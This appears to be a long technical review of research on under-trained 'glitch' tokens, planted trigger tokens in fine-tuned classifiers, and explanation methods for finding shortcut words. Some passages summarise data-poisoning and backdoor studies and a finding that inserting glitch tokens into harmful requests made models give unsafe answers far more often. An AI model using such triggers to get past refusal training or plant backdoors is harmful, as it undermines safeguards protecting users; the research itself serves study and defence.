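The method works well on OLMo, whose training data is public. The weight-based scores correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When the researchers prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed 191 as under-trained, 175 of which were already on the 2% shortlist. The shortlist probably missed more in Qwen1.5, where 83% of the candidates were under-trained, because there is no reason for the problem to stop exactly at the cut-off.

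The prompting test doesn't measure training frequency alone. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but the smaller model failed on four times as many tokens. It may have trained on less text, or it may need more examples to learn a token.

### What newer models do with them

When Land and Bartolo tested suspicious strings on OpenAI's models, every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. The models replaced a string with something else and then failed to distinguish the two, or repeated text endlessly. GPT-4o's new tokenizer solved the problem for the old strings but introduced new problematic strings, including phrases that apparently come from Chinese advertisements.

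In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, so outsiders could inspect the token vectors of a model with a tokenizer closely related to that one. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens and extends the vocabulary used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the lengths of these vectors to infer what the model had trained on. It found about 936 tokens with very short vectors, or 0.5% of the vocabulary, close to the share in Llama 3. A reader objected that many things besides frequency affect a vector's length, and that the inference depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay. The count was also not checked by prompting, so these tokens are best treated as candidates for barely trained tokens.

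In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary met this definition.

These figures don't mean that the problem has grown since 2024. Models can miscount the letters of a word they otherwise handle well, and 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting test. Counting only failures to repeat, glitch tokens still make up 7% to 10% of the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B has 11,733 of them, compared with the 556 that Land and Bartolo found in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary and counted a token only if the model's probability of repeating it was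 below 1%, while Tang and colleagues tested every token and counted any that the model didn't copy exactly. Many of Tang and colleagues' glitch tokens are probably imperfectly learned rather than barely trained.

Their remedy is a useful experiment because it changes the tokens without changing the text. For each glitch token, they search for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string and give the model that sequence instead. One example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. The model describes a game about building forts when it receives the name as a single token, but describes the icon library when it receives the name in smaller pieces. Across the ten models, the replacement fixed 85% of the glitch tokens.

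The results also indicate that a glitch token usually doesn't stop a model from using the rest of a text. Tang and colleagues placed glitch tokens in 500 sentences for each of three models and asked questions that depended only on the other words. Replacing the glitch token changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Replacement also had little effect in two multiple-choice benchmarks, which resemble classification because the model picks from fixed options. It applied to 339 question attempts across the ten models, and changed four answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

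But in another of their experiments, glitch tokens had a large effect on models' decisions about whether to refuse harmful requests. The researchers inserted the tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. With the same strings spelled out in ordinary tokens, the figure fell to 6.1%. Refusing a request is a different task from labelling a text, and refusal training may be unusually sensitive to strange input. Still, each request contained the same characters both times, so the change can't be due to a difference in meaning between two words, which was a possible explanation in the synonym attacks.

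Evidence on the latest closed models is thin. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) and a user's bug report about GPT-6 as examples of glitch tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* does not describe a barely trained token, since the prompt consists of "see the below" and a dash, none of which is rare. Claude Opus 5 responded with invented conversations and other text, which Hruss attributes to the model completing what looked like an unfinished prompt.

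### Planted tokens in fine-tuned classifiers

Developers can turn a language model into a classifier by prompting it to answer with a label, or by fine-tuning it on labelled texts, often with a LoRA adapter. Fine-tuning can make the model associate a label with a token that is already well trained. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LoRA Users Beware*, using models with 22 million to 24 billion parameters and four datasets, including IMDb.

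They chose one label and inserted extra tokens only into training texts with that label. They varied three main things:

- the share of that label's texts that received an insertion: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%
- the amount inserted: a single token, or 5% or 10% of the text's length
- the kind of token: dates, country names or HTML tags

They also varied the position of the insertions and the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights the adapter has. After fine-tuning, they tested each model on clean texts and on texts with insertions.

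In one experiment, the researchers inserted one date into every training review with a particular label. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, half of which were positive and half negative. The model trained on the altered reviews gave 24,686 of the test reviews (98.7%) the label that went with dates in training. A model fine-tuned on clean data gave that label to 14,003. Since only half the test reviews had that label, the manipulated model could not have been right on more than about 51% of them.

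In that experiment, every training review with the chosen label had a date, and the insertions added none to the others, so the model could reach full training accuracy from the dates alone. If only half of the label's reviews contain a date, a date still identifies the label, but a review without one has the other label only two-thirds of the time. The model can then improve its training accuracy by learning from the other words too.

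For the more demanding conditions, Mateos Salles and colleagues report the gap in accuracy between texts with matching insertions and clean texts. When insertions made up 10% of the text in half of the examples, the gap on IMDb for the smallest model was 20.1 points at a LoRA rank of 1 and 7.0 points at a rank of 64. For Llama 3 8B, it was below one point at every rank. They conclude that higher-rank adapters make a model more robust to many insertions, although the gap grew with rank when only one token was inserted.

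However, the gap is a poor measure of reliance for accurate models. A model that is right on 95% of clean reviews can gain at most five points from the inserted tokens, even if those tokens would override all other evidence. Larger adapters and Llama 3 8B may appear robust partly because they are more accurate on clean reviews. A better test is to put the tokens in texts with the opposite label and count how many predictions flip, as the experiment with one date effectively did.

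Even Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, also had a gap of 12.3 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, its clean accuracy was at most 87.7%, lower than the 93.4% that the much smaller RoBERTa reached on IMDb in the synonym experiments. The shortcut seems to have interfered with learning to classify reviews by their content.

These results provide little evidence about rare words. Even the lowest non-zero share, 25%, is 3,125 IMDb reviews, while Lelle needed only about 25 planted examples for a reliable backdoor. The inserted dates also varied, so the model must have learned to recognise dates in general. Dates, country names and HTML tags are common in pretraining text.

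The study also does not check for naturally occurring rare clues. It defines a token as spurious if the label is much less uncertain given that token than given others. Any word that occurs only once meets this definition. To show that ordinary tokens are seldom good predictors, the researchers left out every token found in fewer than 50 texts, which removes the words most likely to be perfectly linked to a label by chance.

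They also looked for signs of the shortcut in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each token. Attention was more concentrated in texts with insertions. They suggest investigating a dataset if the average entropy of attention for one label is below 95% of that for another. Because this test compares class averages, a word that misleads the model in only six reviews would hardly change the result.

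Rewriting the texts with a language model lowered the manipulation's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. The rewriting removed HTML tags well but tended to keep dates and names, which look like real content. A follow-up, *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, develops paraphrasing as a filter for fine-tuning data.

### Low confidence in a token, high confidence in a label

Research on text generation seems at first to contradict the idea that rare words make models overconfident. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (Parashar, Chagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well LLaDA, a diffusion language model, predicts tokens of different frequencies. Such a model starts from a text in which many tokens are masked and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers masked tokens in texts used for training mathematical reasoning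 and recorded the probability LLaDA gave each correct token.

| Occurrences of the token in the data | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.68 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.84 |
| More than 100,000 | 0.88 |

The gap between rare and common tokens widened when more of the text was masked. A second diffusion model, Dream, showed the same trend. The counts come from post-training data, used after pretraining, so tokens in the rarest group are not necessarily barely trained. That group includes "hit", "Organ" and "Principle", which are common in general English but not in solutions to math problems.

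Parashar and colleagues call this probability "confidence", but it is the probability of the correct token, even when the model gives another token a higher one. A classifier's confidence is usually the probability of its top prediction. If LLaDA gave a wrong token a probability of 0.98 and the right one 0.01, its confidence would be 0.98 in the usual sense but 0.01 in the table. The table therefore shows that the model predicts rare tokens less well, but not that its top prediction has a lower probability when the correct token is rare.

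In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring uncertainty. They found that entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, was higher on average for glitch tokens than for normal ones. This result also concerns how a model predicts tokens rather than how it classifies a text that contains a glitch token.

Even a perfect model would usually give a rare word a low probability. After "the film is", there are many possible adjectives, and "soporific" is an unlikely one. Once the word is there, the question for a classifier is which label goes with it. If the two labels are equally common, and the word is the only evidence, Bayes' rule gives

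p(negative | word) = p(word | negative) / [p(word | negative) + p(word | positive)]

Suppose that "soporific" is the next word in 1 of 10,000 negative reviews and 1 of 190,000 positive ones. A model should assign the word a very low probability in either case, but should also be 95% confident that a review containing it is negative. That confidence would still be 95% if the word were 100 times as rare in both kinds of review, because it depends on the ratio of the two frequencies.

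Rare words cause trouble when a model has to learn that ratio from a few examples, as with "lighthouse". Low confidence in producing the word doesn't prevent this, because a language model that classifies by writing its answer only has to produce a label such as "negative", which is common even when the words in the review are rare. Models with separate input and output vectors also use different weights to read a token than to produce it.

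### What remains unmeasured

None of these studies shows how much a barely trained token raises a current language model's confidence in a label. The studies of such tokens mainly test whether models can reproduce and describe them, and Mateos Salles and colleagues measured labels only with common tokens.

Existing data and methods are enough to test whether rarity itself makes a classifier overconfident. A researcher could count how often each token appears in OLMo's public pretraining data and in the fine-tuning data. They could then use Tang and colleagues' replacement method to give the classifier each test text twice, once with the rare token and once with common tokens that spell the same string, and compare the label probabilities with each other and with the true labels. The experiment would also separate tokens that are rare in pretraining from those that are rare only in fine-tuning,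 which could have quite different effects.

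## Finding suspicious words in real datasets with explanations

In an ordinary dataset, unlike one with a planted trigger, nobody knows in advance which words mislead a classifier. Explanation methods can narrow the search. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave an early and influential example in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in online discussion groups. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly.

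LIME's explanation for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

A word found in 22% of the posts is not rare. The names are probably much rarer, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how often they occur. The best-known case of using explanations to find suspicious words is therefore mainly about a common word.

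To test the classifier on other data, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy there was only 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A second classifier, which they had trained after removing many of the misleading words by hand, was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). Someone choosing between the two by newsgroup accuracy would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

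Crowd workers with no background in machine learning could also improve the first classifier. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with the ten most important words in each, and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process once more to produce 250 final classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work.

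The workers could see at most 300 different words over three rounds, and they deleted 200 of them on average. Either most of the classifier's evidence was bad or the workers deleted words freely. They largely agreed, since at least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words.

The workers deleted only 157 words on average when they saw randomly chosen posts. The more effective procedure first gave each word an overall importance

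Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is LIME's score for word j in post i. It then chose posts whose explanations covered as much of this importance as possible. A word that gets the same score in 100 posts is ten times as important as one that gets it in a single post. This makes good use of the workers' time, but they are unlikely to see a post that the classifier gets wrong because of a name it has met twice.

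### Combining explanations across a dataset

An audit of a whole dataset has to combine thousands of explanations into one list of words, and the method of combining them largely determines whether rare words can appear on the list. Suppose a word's attribution in each text is its typical effect μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Over n occurrences, the attributions add up to about nμ, with noise of √n · σ, and their average is about μ, with noise of σ/√n.

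Adding the scores favours common words. According to *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023), a word such as "the" can collect enough noisy scores to rank high even if it is irrelevant to the model. Averaging the scores favours rare words instead. If 30,000 words occur once each and none has any real effect, the highest score will be about 4σ by chance, assuming normally distributed noise, so words with no influence could fill the top of the list.

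Auditors often solve this by leaving out rare words. The word rankings in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) cover 2,000 sentences and include only words that occur at least five times, to make the averages more stable. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) retrains a classifier on several random splits of the data, explains its predictions on the validation texts, and drops keywords that don't recur across enough runs as likely to be spurious. That makes sense for describing what a class is about, but someone looking for shortcuts might be more interested in the dropped words.

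Even the dropped list would miss words that occur in only one text. If that text is in the training part of a split, the method doesn't explain it, and if it is in the validation part, the classifier hasn't learned from it. Finding a link based on a single text requires a new text that contains the same word.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) counted words instead of adding or averaging their scores. They examined LayoutLMv3, a model that classifies scanned documents and extracts information from them using the text, layout and page image. In each document they selected the 1% of words with the strongest attributions, then counted how often each word was selected. Stop words, such as "the" and "of", dominated in every dataset. The researchers suspect that this is largely because these words are so common. A word that occurs 20 times on a page has 20 chances to be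 selected.

Some odd words also ranked high. "Tobacco", "Cigarette" and "Healthy" ranked high for several unrelated types of document in a collection from the tobacco industry. "December" and "31." were prominent for financial reports, and "50,000" for some fields on receipts. These words are worth checking, but the counts don't prove that they are shortcuts. Many companies end their financial year on 31 December, so the date could be a reasonable clue to a financial report. "Tobacco" may rank high for the same reason as the stop words.

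The three best explanation methods in the study also disagreed. For the tobacco industry documents, integrated gradients assigned most of the importance to the text, while an attention-based method assigned up to 80% of it to the page image. If the second method is right, odd words in the text matter much less.

Anyone auditing a dataset also needs to know which tokens an explanation method would select if there were nothing to find. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on random sequences with random labels, including one dataset that contained only full stops and commas. The models could do no better than chance, but the explanations followed consistent patterns. For ModernBERT, a simple gradient method strongly favoured the first position in the sequence, and integrated gradients tended to rank full stops above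 commas. A word's high rank could therefore partly reflect the method's bias.

### Separating shortcuts from genuine clues

A list of influential words usually contains both shortcuts and words that the classifier should use. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) illustrates this with a logistic regression trained on 10,662 sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" had a large positive coefficient because many reviews of the director's films are favourable, but the name doesn't make a sentence positive. "Seagal", an action-film actor's name, was stronger evidence for a negative label than "failure".

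They call a word's link to a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. To estimate this, they look for a sentence that has a similar context but lacks the word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matches "it's rare to see a movie that", and the two sentences have opposite labels. A sentence about the direction of "spielberg" matches one about the direction of "kevin", and both are positive. The average effect of word w is

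τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

where N is the number of sentences containing w, yₛ is the label of such a sentence (1 or −1), and yₛ* is the label of its closest match. A value near 2 or −2 suggests a genuine clue, and a value near 0 suggests a shortcut.

For a word in only one positive sentence, the result is either 0 or 2, depending on a single match. Wang and Culotta therefore also measured how close the matches were. They used all these measurements to train a second classifier to separate genuine words from spurious ones, with examples that people had labelled. Its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 across two sentiment datasets and two toxicity datasets; guessing would give 0.5. On average, it worked about as well when trained on one dataset and applied to another for the same task.

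They then removed words from the original sentiment classifiers, starting with the most suspicious. The AUC rose by up to 20 points on film reviews and 30 on Kindle reviews for sentences in which a shortcut pointed to the wrong label, such as a negative sentence about Spielberg. It fell by about 20 points for sentences in which the shortcut pointed to the right label. There were more of these, so performance on the two groups combined gradually declined.

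The method is least reliable for rare words. Many of its errors were genuine words that didn't occur often enough to have good matches. A word like "soporific" could therefore look spurious, and removing it would make the classifier worse. The rarest words may not have been candidates at all, because the researchers considered only words with large coefficients, at least 1.0 in three of the four datasets. In the earlier example of a logistic regression with a penalty, a word that occurs three times under the same label has a coefficient of only 0.88.

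Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, automated the search, so that nobody has to label words in advance. Their method has three steps:

1. Score every word by how much attention BERT gives it when it forms the vector used for classification. Weight each score by the predicted probability, make it negative if the prediction is negative, and average it over the word's occurrences.
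2. Score the words on a second dataset for the same task, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and rank the words by the difference. "Great" should matter for both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only for films.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms or related terms, and keep it on the list only if this changes the model's accuracy enough. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

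Three crowd workers judged each of the top 50 words after every step. The table shows the percentage that they considered shortcuts.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The crowd workers decided whether a word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in, but they could not judge whether BERT relied on it. The kitchen list consists largely of products and brands, such as "utensils" and "Cuisinart", so a score of 100% is unsurprising. The evidence that BERT relied on the listed words comes mainly from the third step, which has the same weakness as the synonym attacks, since an edited sentence can be stranger than the original, as in "keep loaf I made fresh".

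One experiment used biographies of surgeons and physicians in which gender strongly predicted occupation, which encouraged BERT to use gendered words. Some of the words the method should find were therefore known in advance. Of 12 gendered words, including "she" and "mr.", the method placed nine among its top 50, though these words are common.

The researchers also masked the confirmed shortcut words during training and tested the models on other datasets. Accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.4 points across six pairs of datasets. The small gains suggest that these words weren't a major cause of errors.

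The treatment of rare words is the most relevant detail here. Wang and colleagues noticed that words with very few occurrences could get very high scores by accident, as one would expect from averages. So they adjusted the scores:

adjusted score = log(importance) − λ / log(1 + c)

where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried values of λ from 4 to 10. Even at 4, if the logarithms are natural, a word that occurs once needs about 180 times the importance of a word that occurs 1,000 times to get the same adjusted score. A word that occurs five times needs about five times the importance.

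The penalty removes words that scored high by accident, but also words that did decide the few texts in which they occurred. The average alone can't distinguish the two. Applying leave-one-out to each of those texts would, and would take very little computation because there are few of them.

### Testing patterns without attributions

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) started from the data instead of explanations of a model's predictions. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, batches of 40 training texts without their labels. For each batch, it suggested up to five superficial patterns and wrote each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one piece of code checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word.

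From 5,000 MNLI sentence pairs, GPT-4o produced 625 candidate patterns. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172. They applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split between labels at least as uneven as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. They used 70% of the pairs to find significant patterns and the other 30% to check them. They kept the ten highest-scoring patterns that were not too similar to one another.

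A link between a pattern and a label in the data doesn't prove that a model uses the pattern, so the researchers then edited the texts. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the results. If the edits lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant, the researchers concluded that the model was using the pattern. People checked 100 accepted edits from MNLI and a toxicity dataset and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

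BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both relied on word overlap between the two sentences and on negation. Three patterns that combined negation or words such as "always" with other cues affected only BERT. Single-word attribution lists would have missed many of these patterns, since no single word represents overlap or sentence length.

The researchers also retrained the models on data in which the patterns were less informative. The most effective method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, from 52.4% to 65.0%. In the toxicity dataset, CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns that included religious and racial terms. On this dataset, retraining raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and identity group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

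For sentiment, the test confirmed none of the five testable patterns on SST-2 and none of the eight on IMDb. The patterns were lists of words such as "stupid" and "excellent", and removing these words changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because sentiment words are central to the task.

Despite that result, BERT may still use these words. An edit that removes "stupid" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in another way, and a good classifier should recognise both versions. The datasets may also still contain shortcuts. None of the published sentiment patterns contains a name such as "Spielberg", so the method never tested the kind of word that Wang and Culotta found in film reviews.

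UNMASK would almost never detect an individual rare word. The prompt specifies patterns that recur in at least a few of the 40 texts in a batch. A word found in one text in 10,000 has an expected count of 0.5 in the sample of 5,000, so it has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample.

The statistical test also limits how rare a detectable pattern can be. A pattern must occur at least five times, but with three equally common labels, even five occurrences under one label are too few. Their p-value is about (1/3)⁵, or 0.0041, just above the cut-off of 0.00399 after correction for multiple testing. A pattern therefore needs at least six occurrences among the 3,500 texts in the first part of the test, which corresponds to about 670 in the whole of MNLI. The z-test is far more sensitive to rare words, although it can't detect those with fewer than about 13 occurrences in SNLI.

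Code can combine many rare words, such as company names, into one pattern that might occur often enough. This works if the names are all linked to the same label. Links that arise by chance favor different labels, so they tend to cancel out when combined.

The rarest of the ten MNLI patterns also shows how little evidence a small sample provides. It requires a word such as "always" or "every" in the first sentence and one such as "never" or "no" in the second, and it covers 1% of contradictions. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that the researchers confirmed for BERT. But they had only 27 usable pairs, and the drop wasn't statistically significant. They estimate that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that large. They count the pattern as unused by either model, but the result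 seems inconclusive, at least for BERT.

### Attributions sorted by training frequency

No published study appears to have grouped a classifier's predictions by the training frequency of the words they relied on and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022) come closest in *Towards Explainability in NLP*, which compares attribution with word frequency. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT on SST-2, AG News and SNLI, then scored the words in 1,000 test texts with SHAP, which estimates a word's average effect over many combinations of the other words.

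Dong and colleagues then compared words in the top 30% by score with all words of the same part of speech. In many cases, the high-scoring words had a lower mean training frequency, but the results varied between models and datasets. Their median frequency was not clearly different. They concluded that the relationship between frequency and attribution was "not certain".

A few extremely common words can dominate a mean. If high-scoring verbs include fewer instances of "is", their mean frequency falls sharply, even when the model gives rare verbs no special weight. The median is less sensitive to this, so the result is more consistent with a model that discounts very common words than with one that favours rare ones.

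The comparison is also too coarse to detect occasional reliance on a rare word. SST-2 sentences in the study average 17 words, so the top 30% is about five words. If one rare word determined a prediction, the average would combine it with about four others.

*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) plots word importance against frequency for an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The most important sentiment words all scored above 0.8, including some with low frequencies. But this LSTM had an extra component that learned to select important words, so an ordinary LSTM might behave differently.

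Measurements inside models give some reason to expect rare words to have more influence. In attention, a token's contribution depends on its attention weight and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that these vectors were longer for rarer words in BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.75, or 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas. But this BERT model was only pretrained and had not been fine-tuned to classify texts.

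*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) recorded the gradients for each token during training and found that their combined size was smaller for more frequent tokens. These gradients indicate how much training was still adjusting a token's vector, which doesn't establish how much the finished model relied on that token.

Other work suggests that classifiers favour frequent words. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a classifier with a single attention layer. After training, the classifier selects tokens by their average signed frequency, which counts occurrences in positive texts as positive and occurrences in negative texts as negative.

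Suppose "lighthouse" occurs once in each of six negative reviews out of 25,000, and all reviews have the same length. Its score is proportional to −6. A common word that occurs once in each of 2,750 positive and 2,250 negative reviews has a score proportional to 500. The model would give more weight to the common word, although "lighthouse" predicts the label perfectly in the training data. It is unclear how far this applies to a pretrained model with many layers.

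*Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) gives examples in which classifiers with ordinary attention chose the wrong label because they gave too little weight to an important but infrequent word and too much to common words with no emotional content. The paper uses these examples to illustrate the benefits of its own training method, so they show that classifiers can underuse rare words, but not how often they do.

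## A test with planted words: which explanation methods find them

When two explanation methods disagree about a real review, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows which words the classifier used. Bastings and colleagues therefore taught classifiers to rely on made-up words, much as attackers plant triggers, and checked which methods ranked those words first. They published the test in 2021 and revised it in 2022.

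### How the test works

The researchers added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and inserted them at random positions in copies of texts from three datasets: SST-2, IMDb and Toxicity, a collection of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. The inserted tokens alone determined the label of each copy. There were three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one new token marks label 0 and another marks label 1.
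- **Token in context:** the same two tokens mark the labels, but only if a third new token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Two of the researchers, Filippova and Ebert (2022), give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" in a later summary, also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. The original sentence was positive, but the label is 0 (negative) because "zeroa" comes first. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a model could not succeed by reacting to that token alone.

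After training on each mixed dataset, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT classified at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The other words in the planted texts were therefore no help, and the models trained on mixed data must have been using the inserted tokens. Learning this shortcut lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average.

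The main score, precision at k, is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Suppose a method ranks the words of the example as "zeroa", "charming", "fun", "onea", "movie", "and", "a". The planted tokens are "zeroa" and "onea", so k is 2. Only one of them is in the top two, so precision is 0.5. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list you have to read to find every planted token, averaged over all texts. For this text, the rank is 4.

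### Which methods found the tokens

The table shows precision for four methods and for random rankings. Integrated gradients used 1,000 steps and a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and UNK tokens for the LSTM. LIME made 3,000 altered copies of each text, with UNK in place of the removed words.

| Model and method | SST-2, single token | SST-2, token in context | SST-2, ordered pair | IMDb, token in context |
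|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
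| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was the best method and gradient times input was one of the worst. The reverse was true for the linear model described earlier, where gradient times input gave exactly the right scores and the gradient norm did not. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut but often missed part of a two-token shortcut. The gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5 on two-token shortcuts, which suggests that it typically found only one of the two tokens.

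Precision doesn't show how far down the ranking a method puts the shortcut tokens it misses. With the token-in-context shortcut on IMDb, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT, but its mean rank was 97, so a developer would have had to read through 97 tokens, on average, to find both parts of the shortcut. The gradient norm had a mean rank of 2.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works better on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which let information skip past layers and may make its gradients less noisy. The failure of gradient times input probably has another cause. One of the first things BERT does with a token's vector is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's components and rescales the result to a standard size. Stretching the vector beforehand therefore makes no difference to the output. The gradient gᵢ measures how the output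 responds to small changes in the vector xᵢ, so it has nothing to register in the direction of xᵢ itself, and

gᵢ · xᵢ ≈ 0

for every token, however important it is. This applies to the combined vector of word and position that enters the normalisation step. The ranking would then depend mostly on rounding errors.

Two other results fit this explanation. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients only scales the vectors from zero to full length, so it should produce the same ranking as gradient times input. On BERT, the two methods had identical precision, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Adding the same number to every component also leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the gradient's components should average to zero, although its length need not be zero. Some researchers use that average as a token's score, and its precision on BERT was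 only 0.34 to 0.46.

### How much the settings matter

Changing the baseline of integrated gradients could matter more than changing the method. For BERT and a single planted token in SST-2, a baseline of zeros gave a precision of 0.29, compared with 0.71 for mask tokens and 0.79 for padding tokens, which normally fill the unused space after a short text. On IMDb, precision fell to 0.28 with padding tokens and rose to 0.99 with mask tokens. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most cases.

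The precision of integrated gradients also depended on which output it explained. With mask tokens as the baseline, precision on Toxicity's single-token shortcut was 0.70 for the model's raw output but only 0.28 for the probability calculated from it. This may be because a planted token pushes the probability so close to 0 or 1 that it levels off along much of the path from the baseline to the input. On the same task, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies of the text to 0.98 with 1,000.

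These choices also affect studies that use an explanation method as a tool. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models less dependent on shortcuts, identifies shortcut tokens using integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, the setting that did so badly on BERT. But it scores each token by the length of its attribution vector instead of adding up the components, which may avoid the cancellation.

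Bastings and colleagues report only one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little. But the gap between 0.99 and 0.29 is too large for that to matter, especially since gradient times input did poorly on BERT in all nine tests.

### What to make of "eastwood"

The choice of explanation method can change what a developer concludes about a classifier. Suppose a developer suspects that a BERT sentiment classifier treats certain names as evidence for a label, and checks an SST-2 sentence that contains "eastwood". The gradient norm ranks the name as the most important token, which seems to confirm the suspicion. Gradient times input ranks it last, which seems to refute it. Integrated gradients ranks it in the middle. In the paper, LIME also ranks it last, but the later summary puts LIME's ranking in the middle.

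The planted-word test gives the developer a reason to trust the gradient norm over gradient times input. It doesn't prove that "eastwood" drove the prediction, since nobody planted that name or verified its effect. The gradient norm also has no sign, so it can't show which label the name supported.

Another problem with relying on the test here is that every text in it contained tokens that decided the label. It therefore measured how often a method missed a real shortcut, but not how often it reported a false one. Every ranking puts some token first, even if the classifier weighs twenty words about equally. The developer could get better evidence by replacing "eastwood" with other directors' names in many sentences and recording how the probability changes.

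### New words, but not rare ones

The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary but not rare in training. The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the 25,000 IMDb training reviews, that would be 5,000 extra texts, or about 2,500 for each of the two tokens in the single-token version. Each token would then be nearly as common as "old" is in the original reviews.

The test shows whether a method can find a word that the model has learned to treat as decisive. A method that easily finds the planted word "zeroa" might still miss a word such as "lighthouse", which occurs in six reviews and may have a weaker effect that varies from text to text.

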